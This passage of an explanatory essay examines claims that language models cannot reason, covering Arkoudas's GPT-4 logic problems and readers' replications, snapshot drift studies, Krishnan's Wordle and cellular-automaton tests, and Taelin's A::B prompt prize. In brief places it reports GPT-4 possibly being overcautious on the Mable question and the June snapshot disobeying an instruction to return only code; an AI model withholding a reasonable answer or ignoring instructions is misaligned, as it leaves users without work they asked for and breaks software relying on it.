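GPT-4 answered that both arrived between 8:50 and 9:00, which is the gap between the two correct ranges. It had applied Nancy's departure times to Tom. Arkoudas then described a schedule that meets every condition, with Tom travelling from 8:30 to 9:10 and Nancy from 8:15 to 8:45. GPT-4 rejected it, saying that 8:45 is 30 minutes after 8:30.

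GPT-4's self-contradictions troubled Arkoudas most. Asked when the entropy (roughly, the uncertainty) of several variables together can exceed the sum of their separate entropies, it wrote down the correct formula, which implies that this never happens, and then explained when it happens. Another problem describes a stack of five blocks, in which the second from the top is green and the fourth is not, and asks whether a green block must sit directly on top of a non-green one. The statement is true because the third block is either green, and sits on the non-green fourth, or not green, and sits under the green second. GPT-4 tried two ways of colouring the other blocks and wrongly claimed that one of them contained no such pair. A single counterexample would have disproved the statement, but GPT-4 called the matter undecided. When Arkoudas pointed out the mistake, it declared the statement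 proved, although it had tried only two of the eight possible colourings.

### From 21 transcripts to "can't reason"

Set out in steps, Arkoudas's argument runs as follows:

1. The problems are new or disguised, so GPT-4 could not simply recall the answers.
2. GPT-4 solved none of them, and its explanations contain invalid steps and contradictions.
3. It went on making the same errors after he pointed them out. They are therefore not the slips of a careless or tired reasoner, but signs that it lacks basic concepts such as entailment and membership of a set.
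4. Anything that lacks those concepts cannot reason.

Arkoudas took this to refute the claims that GPT-4 reasons as well as the average person who can reason, and that it reasons well enough to serve as a ready-made component in science, medicine or engineering.

Arkoudas's argument depends mostly on inferring missing concepts from repeated errors. Without that inference, he has only 21 wrong answers, which a model that often reasons correctly could also produce. The inference requires the errors to be consistent, and he gave little evidence that they were. He warned that GPT-4's output varies and wrote that in his experience the errors "tend to be robust", but for nearly every problem he didn't say how many fresh attempts he made. His main evidence that errors persist comes from follow-up questions in the same chat, where GPT-4's earlier mistakes were part of the prompt, as they were when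 it kept sending Newman's goat across the river. Even in the same chat, GPT-4 corrected its entropy answer after one question, which is hard to reconcile with a missing concept.

Arkoudas expected people to accuse him of cherry-picking and replied that there is nothing wrong with it when you are looking for faults. His examples are a car dealer who can't defend a flat tyre by pointing to the other three, a sorting program that has to work on every input, and a bridge that is no use if it is only 90% likely to stand. This is a good answer if the question is whether engineers can rely on GPT-4 unsupervised, because one confirmed failure on an elementary problem is enough to say no. But it doesn't help show whether GPT-4 reasons as well as an average person, because that requires comparing their success rates, and he measured neither. By the same reasoning, a few sound derivations on new problems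 would be enough to refute his sweeping claim that GPT-4 is "utterly incapable" of reasoning.

### What happened when readers tried them

Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, soon went looking for such derivations. One of them, owenversteeg, pasted six of the problems into the ordinary ChatGPT window with GPT-4 selected and no special prompting, and reported correct answers to five. Other readers had mixed results:

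| Problem | GPT-4's answer to Arkoudas | What Hacker News readers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Was Mable alive at noon? | Impossible to say | Correct for one reader; for another, it depended on the instructions |
| Is Boston to the left or right of someone in South Dakota facing Texas? | Right (it is to the left) | Correct for one reader, wrong for another |
| Stacked blocks | Undecided | Correct |
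| Tom and Nancy's commute | Both between 8:50 and 9:00 | Correct |
| Entropy | Possible if the variables are dependent | Correct |
| Which cards to turn over | Wrong | Wrong |
| Count 27 negation signs | 28, and on other tries 50 and 54 | 27 in three chats out of ten |
| Multiply two numbers of its own choosing | Wrong | Wrong, with a different range of numbers |

The five successes call for some caution because owenversteeg didn't post the replies. Another reader complained that none of the paper's critics showed their work. The missing replies hardly matter for the Mable problem, since anyone can recognise a right answer, but they matter more for the commute problem, where it would be easy to accept a plausible answer with the wrong times.

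The card problem is a version of the Wason selection task, a classic of the psychology of reasoning. Seven cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other, show 50, 16, red, yellow, 23, green and 30. Which ones must you turn over to test the rule that if a card is showing a multiple of 4, the other side is yellow? The answer is 16, red and green, because a multiple of 4 behind the red or the green would break the rule. In the answer Arkoudas printed, GPT-4 chose 16, yellow, 50 and 30. owenversteeg also got a wrong answer, but objected to the wording, because if "showing" refers only to the visible side, the rule concerns only the 16. The objection is fair, but GPT-4's printed answer is wrong on either reading, since neither gives a reason to turn over the 50, the 30 or the yellow card. A stronger objection to the problem was that fewer than 10% of the 36 university students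 in the original study had got it right, so a model can fail it and still do as well as most people.

Readers also asked which version of GPT-4 Arkoudas had used. The paper doesn't specify a snapshot. One reader, owenversteeg, wondered whether Arkoudas had run the problems on GPT-3.5 by mistake, and wrote to him with a link to the discussion. Such a mistake seems unlikely, because Arkoudas knew the older model's failures well enough to reuse two problems it had got wrong in January, and other readers got some of the same errors from GPT-4.

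Arkoudas partly answered these critics in the paper itself. He warned that the same prompt might produce a different output, and added in a footnote that OpenAI could deploy a different version of GPT-4 at any time. Both caveats are correct, and they explain how an honest attempt to repeat his results might fail. They also weaken his case, because an answer that changes from one run or one month to the next is poor evidence that the model permanently lacks a concept.

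### Chance, selection and wording

The fullest record in the Hacker News discussion concerns the negation signs. A reader asked GPT-4 in ten new chats whether the number of signs was odd or even, warning it not to be off by one. It counted 24 once, 25 once, 26 five times and 27 three times. Someone who asked only once could have reported either a success or a failure in good faith. Arkoudas's readers often recommended asking several times and taking the most common answer. A commenter on *LLMs can't reason?*, a largely supportive post on the linguistics blog Language Log, pointed to research in which this method had worked well. It would have failed here, because the most common answer, 26, was wrong.

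Luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the other problems. Even if GPT-4 had an even chance on each, it would get five out of five right only about one time in 32, and five out of five wrong just as rarely. But Arkoudas was looking for failures, and he didn't say how many problems GPT-4 solved. If a tester tries many problems once and keeps the ones the model gets wrong, some of those will be problems it usually gets right. The next person to try the collection will then see a better score even if the model hasn't changed. Readers' reports have a similar bias, because people whose results contradict a paper have more reason to post them.

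Small differences in the prompt may also have mattered. One reader put the Mable question to GPT-4 through another website at a temperature of 0.5. With no system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question), GPT-4 replied that it had no information about noon. When the system prompt described a helpful assistant who was good at reasoning, it replied that one could reasonably assume she was alive. The reader ran each version only once, so the difference may be chance. It is also what one would expect if GPT-4 had the ability all along and was being overcautious. Some readers defended the caution, arguing that Mable might have died and been revived around midday.

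Others suspected that OpenAI had seen the paper and taught ChatGPT the answers. As evidence, one reader changed some of the prompts slightly and reported that GPT-4 got them all wrong. For example, it gave 1,728 × 2,359 as 4,076,992 instead of 4,076,352. But nobody in the discussion reported that GPT-4 could do the original multiplication, so this failure isn't evidence of special training. The Boston error was also still turning up, though such training should have removed it.

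A less conspiratorial explanation is that the model had changed for other reasons. Readers quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that API snapshots stayed fixed while the ChatGPT models changed constantly. The readers may therefore have tested a different model from Arkoudas's.

### How much an update could change

*How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a study from the same summer, measured such changes by giving the same prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. One prompt asked whether 17,077 is a prime number and told the model to think step by step. The March snapshot found the square root, listed the primes below it and correctly answered yes. The June snapshot answered no without showing any steps.

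The first version of the study used 500 such questions, and according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many users already believed the model had been getting worse, and the figures seemed to confirm this.

All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answers "yes" would score 100% and one that always answers "no" would score zero, though neither can recognise a prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the model on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March snapshot nearly always answered "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always answered "composite". In their view, both snapshots were equally bad at the task, and only the default answer had changed.

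Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own in a later version of the study. Their published breakdown gives these accuracies for GPT-4:

| Numbers tested | March snapshot | June snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

If the original test had contained only composite numbers, it would have shown GPT-4 improving to near-perfect accuracy. Across all 1,000 numbers, accuracy still fell by about 33 percentage points, to roughly the 50% expected from random guessing.

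The March snapshot scored 70.4% on Chen and colleagues' composites but nearly always guessed "prime" on Narayanan and Kapoor's. The choice of numbers probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues picked composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so the last digit is enough to show that they aren't prime. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately left out every number with a factor below 30. The March snapshot could apparently spot the easy composites and did little checking of the hard ones. For 19,997, it listed all the primes it needed to divide by, then stated that none of them worked without showing any division. The number is prime, so the reply earned full marks. Arkoudas had objected to benchmarks because they reward a right answer even when there is no derivation behind it.

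A second test in the later version is harder to dismiss, because a model could not do well on it by always giving the same answer. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a short range. A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by adding up the squares of its digits and repeating the process with each result. For example, 13 is happy because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. The average length of its replies fell from over 2,000 characters to 10, because the June snapshot did not follow the instruction to work step by step and left out the written working. When the team removed that instruction, the March snapshot did badly too, at 27.0%.

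Narayanan and Kapoor had likewise described the first version's results as a change in behaviour, not capability. A model gets its capabilities from its main training, which is so expensive that companies don't repeat it for an existing model. Later fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent, affects which of those capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. They conceded that this is little comfort to a user whose prompt has stopped working.

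The study's programming test shows how a marking rule can also produce an apparent decline. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 easy problems from a programming site, told it to write only code, and sent each reply to the site's automatic judge. The pass rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June snapshot had begun to wrap its code in marks that format it for a chat window, and the judge could not run code that contained them. Once the team stripped out the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, so the code had improved. The June snapshot had still disobeyed the instruction, which would break any software that relied on getting only code.

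None of these tests used Arkoudas's problems, so they make it plausible that an update changed GPT-4's answers to some of them but don't show that one did. His transcripts can't show whether one did either, because he didn't name the snapshot he used. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed contamination and sensitivity to the prompt among the hard problems in testing language models. Arkoudas took great care to avoid contamination, but he gave GPT-4 most of his problems in only one wording.

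### A similar collection, a year later

Ernest Davis, whose records of GPT-3's failures came up earlier, ran a comparable test of GPT-4 in August 2023 with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They used 105 original problems in science and mathematics, at school and university level, and gave the model access to a code interpreter and to Wolfram Alpha, a calculation service. Arkoudas's transcripts show no sign of such help. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, reported that the reasoning model o1-preview did significantly better on the same collection but was still well short of perfect. It often failed on problems that involved spatial reasoning. Arkoudas's list has three of that kind: the direction of Boston, the five people in a row, and an arrangement of furniture on a grid. On the furniture problem, GPT-4 had proposed one faulty layout after another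 before wrongly concluding that no solution existed.

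## Rohit Krishnan's tests with Wordle and the Game of Life

Arkoudas's problems were slow to mark because somebody had to read every derivation. The writer Rohit Krishnan wanted tasks that were easy to set and grade but that the best models still failed. He described his search in *What can LLMs never do?*, an essay published on his blog, Strange Loop Canon, on 23 April 2024. He settled on word games, Sudoku and cellular automata, patterns that evolve by simple rules.

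### Word grids, Wordle and Sudoku

A word grid is a square of letters that spells words both across and down, such as this one:

```
B I T
I C E
T E N
```

Krishnan asked for grids with sides of three, four and five letters, and reported that every leading model failed, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The task is awkward for a program that writes from left to right and can't erase, because every letter belongs to two words and a poorly chosen second row can make it impossible to complete the words going down.

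The models also failed at Sudoku and Wordle. In Sudoku, the player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. In Wordle, the player has six guesses to find a hidden five-letter word. After each guess, the game shows which letters are in the right place, which belong elsewhere in the word and which are not in it. If the word is APPLE and the guess is ALONE, the player learns that A and E are in the right place, L belongs elsewhere, and O and N are not in the word.

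Krishnan tried to rule out some other explanations for the failures. He argued that unfamiliarity with the rules wasn't the cause, because the models' training text must include them. He put spaces between the letters in case tokens were hiding them, but this didn't help. He also gave the models several chances and showed them their earlier answers, but they often started over instead of correcting the one wrong square.

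These checks leave some doubt. A model can be trained on many explanations of Wordle without getting much practice at playing it. Spaces separate the letters of a guess, but the model still has to find a word that fits, and it may represent that word only as one or two tokens. *WORDLE Arena for LLMs*, a website that sets models the daily puzzle, attributes early models' strange mistakes to this tokenization, which might split MOGUL into MOG and UL. Repeated tries in one chat also aren't independent, as Newman's goat example showed.

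Krishnan didn't say how many games he ran. In *clembench*, Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) had run 30 games of Wordle with GPT-4's March snapshot at temperature 0. GPT-4 scored under 5 out of 100, about what a player would get by winning five of the 30 games on the fourth guess. When the team added a clue to the word's meaning, the score rose to nearly 50. This suggests that GPT-4 could find five-letter words but struggled to use the feedback about letters. The format may have made this harder. In a game the team printed, GPT-4 had to write each guess before its explanation, so the explanation couldn't help it choose.

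### Two cellular automata by hand

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each either on (1) or off (0). All the cells update at once at every step, and each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its neighbours. In an elementary automaton, the cells form a single row and each cell's neighbours are the cells on either side. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule lists eight new values for the middle cell, one for each pattern. Rule 110 assigns 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0 to the patterns from 111 down to 000, and it gets its name because 01101110 is 110 in binary.

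Here is one step of Rule 110 on a row of eight cells, treating all cells beyond the ends as off. The row contains each of the eight patterns once.

| Old row | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 001 | 011 | 111 | 110 | 101 | 010 | 100 | 000 |
| New row | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, uses a two-dimensional grid. Despite its name it has no players, because the starting pattern determines everything that follows. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise it dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. One step looks like this:

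```
Before         Live neighbours    After
. . . . .      0 0 0 0 0          . . . . .
. . . . .      1 2 3 2 1          . . # . .
. # # # .      1 1 2 1 1          . . # . .
. . . . .      1 2 3 2 1          . . # . .
. . . . .      0 0 0 0 0          . . . . .
```

The two end cells have one live neighbour each, so they die, while the middle cell has two and survives. The cells directly above and below the middle cell have three each, so they come alive. The next step will make the line horizontal again.

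Such automata make good tests because a computer can generate endless examples and mark the answers, and memorisation is little use. Even a 10 × 10 board has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, as the programmer atroyn pointed out in *GPT Game of life*, a set of experiments on the same question. A single step is easy in one respect, because each new cell depends on at most nine old ones and a model can work out all the cells in parallel. Only a run of several generations needs a long chain of reasoning.

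### What Krishnan's models learned

Krishnan fine-tuned a GPT model on his own examples. It learned Rule 28 and seemed to learn the more complex Rules 90 and 110. The training worked only when he removed labels such as "Initial state" and left just the binary digits. His training rows were 32 cells wide, and the model failed on rows of 64 and 96 cells. It never learned the Game of Life, even on an 8 × 8 grid.

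He then built his own small transformers, trying smaller grids, different training settings, extra layers of a type common in image recognition, and separate position labels for rows and columns. None of these models learned Life. They couldn't learn a simple equation either until he added tokens to mark where each example started and stopped. They also failed on elementary automata, though Krishnan noted that some of those rules are really easy, such as Rule 0, which turns every cell off. If his transformers couldn't learn even that, the set-up was probably faulty, and their failure on Life is weak evidence about transformers in general. Krishnan called them toy models and asked readers to solve the problem or explain it.

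The failure at 64 cells is more informative. Anyone who knows Rule 110 can apply it to a row of any length, so the fine-tuned model must have learned something narrower. This limit may not be permanent, because a model trained at only one width gets no practice with a 33rd cell. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* describes a similar problem with adding numbers. Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues trained a transformer to add 20-digit numbers. It could then add 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy if it was given extra information about each digit's position, compared with about 3% without that information.

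### Goal drift

Krishnan's explanation was "goal drift". A model's attention mechanism determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. Krishnan thought this mechanism isn't selective enough, so the model loses track of what to focus on as a task gets longer. He expected the problem in any task where each step depends on earlier ones. He thought it also explained why a stray instruction in a prompt can divert a model from its task.

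Krishnan distinguished between tasks a model fails because nobody trained it to do them and tasks it fails because of how it is built. Only the second kind could belong on a list of things language models can *never* do. He warned that failures nearly always look like design limits, though they are quite often gaps in training.

Most of his own results fit that warning. A GPT model learned Rule 110 at a width of 32 after fine-tuning, so it had lacked the ability for want of training. The failure at 64 cells could be due to either training or the model's design. So could the failures at word games, since he tested finished models that may have had little practice at them. His attempts to teach transformers the Game of Life came closest to testing the design, because he could supply unlimited data. But another training run may succeed where one failed, just as another prompt may.

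None of these experiments measures drift, because none shows accuracy falling as the number of steps grows. The Game of Life result doesn't fit the hypothesis especially well, since a single generation involves no chain of intermediate results over which a model could drift.

### Accuracy on longer problems

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, had already made measurements of this kind. They chose tasks that they could lengthen gradually, including multiplication and a logic puzzle in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in each house and what they own. GPT-4's accuracy, in figures that Quanta Magazine gives, fell steeply:

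| Task | Size | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 3 digits by 3 digits | 59% |
| Multiplication | 4 digits by 4 digits | 4% |
| Logic puzzle | 2 houses, 2 attributes each | 100% |
| Logic puzzle | 4 houses, 4 attributes each | 10% |
| Logic puzzle | 5 houses, 5 attributes each | 0% |

The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect at the sizes in its training data, which included three-digit by three-digit and four-digit by two-digit problems, but got only 2% right on four-digit by three-digit ones. Krishnan found the same pattern with wider rows. Training on examples with all the working written out didn't help with larger problems either. To check whether tokenization caused the failures, the team trained a smaller model from scratch with a separate token for each digit. It still failed on three-digit multiplication.

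Probability explains much of the decline with length. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and one mistake spoils the answer, then its chance of getting *n* steps right is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 99% per step, it gets all 50 steps of a 50-step task right about 61% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
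| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete a chain about ten times as long with the same success rate. An improvement too small to notice on short tasks can therefore look like a new ability on long ones.

Compounding errors don't account for all of GPT-4's decline. Long multiplication takes nine single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 16 for two four-digit numbers. If each product were equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others, 59% accuracy on the three-digit problems would imply about 39% on the four-digit ones, but GPT-4 got only 4% right. Perhaps it wrote out too little of its working for the longer problems, or had seen far fewer four-digit multiplications in its training text.

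The calculation also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Dziri and colleagues included recovery in one of their proofs. Let ε be the chance of a new mistake at each step, and *c* the chance that a calculation which has gone wrong comes right again. If *s*<sub>*n*</sub> is the probability of being right after *n* steps, then

*s*<sub>*n*</sub> = (1 − ε)*s*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + *c*(1 − *s*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

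and in the long run this settles at *c*/(*c* + ε). The team had lucky accidents in mind, so they took *c* to be far smaller than ε, which makes failure almost certain on a long enough problem. Krishnan made a similar assumption when he wrote that a model can't get halfway through a grid, notice that something looks wrong and recheck it. But a model that writes out its working can check an earlier line and redo it. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps and has a 9% chance at each step of repairing one, its accuracy levels off at 90% however long the task.

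Mathematicians can also prove that some limits come from a model's design. According to Quanta Magazine, Binghui Peng and colleagues showed in December 2024 that multilayer transformers cannot solve certain multi-step problems once the problems are too large for the model's size. Larger models can handle larger problems, so the proof gives no reason to think that transformers can't solve a five-letter word game.

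### Prompts and transformers that succeeded

Krishnan's essay included one counterexample, in which someone he called Lewis prompted Claude 3 Opus to compute several generations of an elementary automaton by writing out the steps. Krishnan added that models could simulate the Game of Life in the same way, though they sometimes made mistakes. So even the models of April 2024 did not reliably fail at elementary automata. This left his narrower claim that a model could not produce the next state directly, without written steps or a program.

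Three months after the essay, *Transformer neural net learns to run Conway's Game of Life* contradicted that claim for models trained on the task by presenting a transformer that could compute the next state. One of Krishnan's readers, who had been surprised by his failure, pointed out that this transformer had only one attention layer.

In September 2024, Berkovich and Buehler reported in *LifeGPT* that a larger transformer, trained on 10,000 random starting grids, predicted at least 99.9% of cells correctly on a 32 × 32 grid whose edges wrap around. At exactly 99.9%, about one of the 1,024 cells in each grid would still be wrong, but after enough training the model usually got every cell right.

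When about half the cells in each training grid were alive, the model did badly on sparser grids, with accuracy sometimes below 80%. Berkovich and Buehler suggested that it had seen too few births, which require exactly three live neighbours. A model trained on grids of every density was almost perfect, though the two training runs also differed in another setting. A similar gap in Krishnan's data could have contributed to his failures, but his essay doesn't give enough detail to tell.

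LifeGPT could also simulate several generations when Berkovich and Buehler fed each prediction back in as the next input. In one test, a single wrong cell early on made the rest of the run diverge from the correct one, as expected when errors compound.

Transformers can also learn elementary automata. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024), they learned to predict the next state of a 20-cell row from its previous ten states, without being told the rule. Every row was 20 cells wide, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have handled the wider rows that Krishnan's model failed on.

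### Wordle and Sudoku in later models

Reasoning models have largely solved Wordle. Snorkel AI's *SnorkelWordle* tested models on 100 rare words. GPT-5 won 94% of its games, Grok 4 93% and Gemini 3 Pro 91%. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, won 62%, and Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller open model, won 10.2%. GPT-4.1's score suggests that a transformer can use Wordle's feedback without long reasoning, though GPT-4 largely failed to. Snorkel AI has since archived the benchmark.

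Models still differ in how well they play longer guessing games. In *WordPolo* (2026), the player has 100 guesses to find a word and gets feedback on meaning instead of letters. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini solved 62% of the puzzles, and Qwen 3 with reasoning solved 12%. On the puzzles it failed to solve, o4-mini kept getting closer throughout the 100 guesses, while Qwen stopped improving after about 20. Qwen's plateau resembles the loss of focus that Krishnan described, but o4-mini's steady progress suggests that the problem is not equally severe in all language models.

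Sudoku has proved much harder. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025), GPT-4o solved none of 1,000 ordinary 9 × 9 puzzles. The prompt asked for only the finished grid, so GPT-4o could not write out its working. Three reasoning models, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, could reason first, but each failed all ten of its puzzles, a sample too small to rule out occasional success. The prompt also banned code and backtracking (trying a digit and undoing it if it leads to a contradiction).

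*Sudoku-Bench* (2025) uses Sudoku variants with extra rules and often no starting digits. The leading models of May 2025 solved 40% to 73% of the 4 × 4 puzzles and almost none of the 9 × 9 puzzles. The newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that by March 2026 GPT-5 had the best result on the 9 × 9 puzzles, at 25.7%.

With a code interpreter, the model only has to write a program and copy the starting grid correctly. A short program can solve any ordinary Sudoku by backtracking, and another can run the Game of Life for thousands of generations without a mistake. One of Krishnan's readers noted in early 2025 that models without chain of thought could write a script for Life, and that DeepSeek-R1 could run Life in an ordinary chat. Krishnan argued that in practice it doesn't matter whether a model can solve such problems by itself, as long as it writes a program when one is needed.

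### Unfamiliar games

Wordle and Sudoku are famous, so success at them may partly reflect practice. In *Show, Don't Tell*, Hora de Carvalho, Knap and Pollice (2024) tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on simple board games and on an invented language for describing Lego structures. At temperature 0, it won 71% of its noughts-and-crosses games against an opponent that moved at random, and lost the rest. A program that plays perfectly won 996 of 1,000 games and drew the other four. Of the 400 Lego structures GPT-4 designed, 16 obeyed the rules that bricks must connect and must not overlap. The team didn't ask it to reason step by step, which they suggested might improve the results.

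Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave newer models the rules of 35 games in a formal language and asked what the board would look like after certain moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the entire position right 95.6% of the time after one move and 73.4% after five. If accuracy fell only because errors compounded from move to move, it would be about 80% after five moves, so compounding explains most of the decline here.

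The team replaced the names in the rules to see how much the models relied on familiar words. Gemini's accuracy after five moves fell to 64.3% with random strings of characters and to 52.3% with ordinary words such as "chair" and "forest". Misleading names lowered accuracy more than meaningless ones, which fits Newman's experience with the goat and the bleem. Gemini also tended to correct rules that looked wrong. One game accidentally lacked a rule that common sense would suggest, and the models played as if it were there. When the team asked Gemini whether the rules contained mistakes, it identified the omission.

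A code interpreter could carry out these moves exactly, because the rules are already in a form that a computer can run. It is less obviously useful in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a best score of 30.2% as of 24 July 2026.

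## Victor Taelin's $10,000 prize for a prompt that works

In April 2024, the month of Krishnan's essay, the programmer Victor Taelin made a bolder claim in a Twitter post called "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve", and then backed it with a $10,000 prize. By GPTs he meant any company's transformer-based language models. *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, reproduces the full post. Taelin wrote that most children could learn the puzzle and solve it in a minute, but that every existing AI failed. He took this as proof that GPTs can't reason outside their training data and will never develop new science.

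Taelin (2024), in *GPTs dumb*, the text of his prompt, described a system called A::B with four symbols: A#, #A, B# and #B. He called these symbols tokens, though they aren't the tokens that a language model reads. Whenever two neighbours have their # signs facing each other, the solver must rewrite them:

| Neighbours | Replacement |
|---|---|
| A# #A | nothing |
| B# #B | nothing |
| A# #B | #B A# |
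| B# #A | #A B# |

Matching letters cancel, and different letters swap places. The solver stops when no # signs face each other. An example from the contest that followed takes 12 steps:

```
Start            A# B# #B A# A# #B #B A# A# #B A# A#
After 1 step     A# A# A# #B #B A# A# #B A# A#
After 4 steps    #B A# A# A# #B A# A# #B A# A#
After 7 steps    #B #B A# A# A# A# A# #B A# A#
After 12 steps   #B #B #B A# A# A# A# A# A# A#
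```

The first step cancels the B# and the #B beside it. The three remaining #B tokens then move left past every A# in their way, which takes three swaps for the first, three for the second and five for the last.

The steps can be done in any order. Each token has its # on one side only, so it can face only one neighbour at a time, and rewriting one pair never interferes with another. There is also a shortcut. Different letters only swap places, so the As and Bs can be handled separately. A# works like an opening bracket and #A like a closing one, matching pairs cancel, and the same goes for the Bs. The answer is the remaining tokens with # in front, followed by those with # behind, each group in its original order. In the example, the seven A# have no #A to match, and the only B# cancels one of the four #B, which leaves three #B followed by seven A#.

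### From seven tokens to twelve

Taelin's post ended with a problem of seven tokens, A# B# B# #A B# #A #B, which reduces to #A B# B#. Many readers took this problem as the challenge. One Manifold user replaced the four distinct tokens with the letters A to D and added some instructions, and GPT-4's only mistake was leaving an extra B# in its answer. Taelin then replied under the prompt that he had typed the seven tokens as a random example and had meant the puzzle in general.

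He next offered $10,000 for a prompt that could solve random 12-token problems, and critics accused him of moving the goalposts. In *A::B Prompting Challenge*, Taelin apologised for the confusion and called his original statement "absolutely wrong", since GPTs could obviously solve seven-token problems. The critics had a point, because he had invited readers to try the puzzle and given them only a seven-token problem. But solving that one problem was never good evidence that a model could solve the puzzle in general. There are only 16,384 possible seven-token problems and about 16.8 million 12-token ones, so random 12-token problems are a better test of whether a model can follow the rules on a string that nobody has prepared it for.

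The original claim had a worse defect. It gave no length, number of tries or success rate, so nobody could say what would refute it. The contest supplied all three:

- Each problem was a random string of 12 tokens that needed between 0 and 24 steps.
- The prompt could contain anything, including code, papers and worked examples, up to 8,000 tokens.
- The model had to give its answer in a single reply of up to 32,000 tokens, with as much written working as it liked.
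- Contestants could use any public transformer model already released, but no fine-tuning, internet access or code interpreter.
- To win, a prompt had to solve 45 problems out of 50.

Taelin recommended three models, all at temperature 0: the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model. He set a deadline of 10 April and had contestants post a cryptographic hash of their prompt, a kind of fingerprint that proves the prompt existed when they posted it, without revealing the text.

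### How contestants got it to work

The first attempts solved only about 10% of the problems, but within 48 hours the success rate had passed 90%, according to the newsletter issue *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*. The winner was Bob, known on Twitter as @futuristfrog. Comments on the Manifold question identify the model as Claude 3 Opus. One user who had read the solution called it "comically long and verbose" for such a simple problem. The winning prompt bore little resemblance to Taelin's short description, so the contest doesn't show that Opus could have solved the puzzle from the original prompt.

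Another contestant, Meta-Sean (2024), wrote the rules as a Python function for Claude 3 Opus and followed it with a worked example that printed the whole string after every step. The model could copy this pattern, rewriting one pair and writing out the new string before looking for the next pair. If run, the function would return most problems unchanged because it splits the text into single characters and never finds a token such as "A#". This bug hardly matters in a prompt, since the model reads the code as a description and doesn't run it.

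cschubiner, in *VictorTaelin prompt challenge*, changed the symbols. A# and #A contain the same two characters in a different order, which makes them easy to confuse, so this prompt replaced #A with %A and #B with %B. A pair then needed rewriting only where a # stood directly next to a %. The prompt also asked the model to propose two possible moves at each step, score them, and check that the chosen move followed the rules. The check was sensible, but the scoring was wasted effort because the order of the moves can't affect the answer. cschubiner also slipped when changing the symbols, and typed B# for %B in the first example.

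Some people suspected that the confusion came from a mismatch between the model's tokens and the puzzle's. A later experiment in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) makes this plausible. GPT-4o-mini counted the letter "a" in unbroken strings of "a" and "b", which reach the model as tokens containing several letters. Even with chain of thought, its accuracy was 45.7% on strings of 10 to 20 letters and 2.0% on strings of 30 to 40. But counting letters is a different task from A::B, and none of the contest entries changed only the symbols, so nobody can say how much the new symbols helped.

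Claude 3 Opus also generated an explanation of its own failures, which Reshetnikov (2024) posted on 7 April. The listed causes were confusion about which pairs to rewrite, a failure to notice mistakes, and possibly "inherent limitations" of language models that would require a new architecture. Yet the same model passed Taelin's test that week. A model's explanation of why it failed is poor evidence of what it can't do, but it can suggest things to try. One useful suggestion here was to check that a string with an even number of tokens stays even, because cancelling removes two tokens and swapping removes none.

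### A cheaper prompt and an older model

Taelin offered a second prize of $2,500 for the cheapest prompt that could solve at least 10 of 12 problems of varying difficulty. The contestant choltha won it with a Claude 3 prompt, which choltha said was essentially the work of another contestant, aniemerg. Running the prompt on all 12 problems cost $2.76. Each request sent the model about 9,000 tokens, or several pages of instructions for a problem of 12 symbols, and got back about 1,300.

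An entry by ismellpillows cost even less, at $1.85, and used the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. Its log shows 11 correct answers out of 12. ismellpillows had posted the hash of the prompt before the deadline but posted the results only afterwards, and choltha kept the prize.
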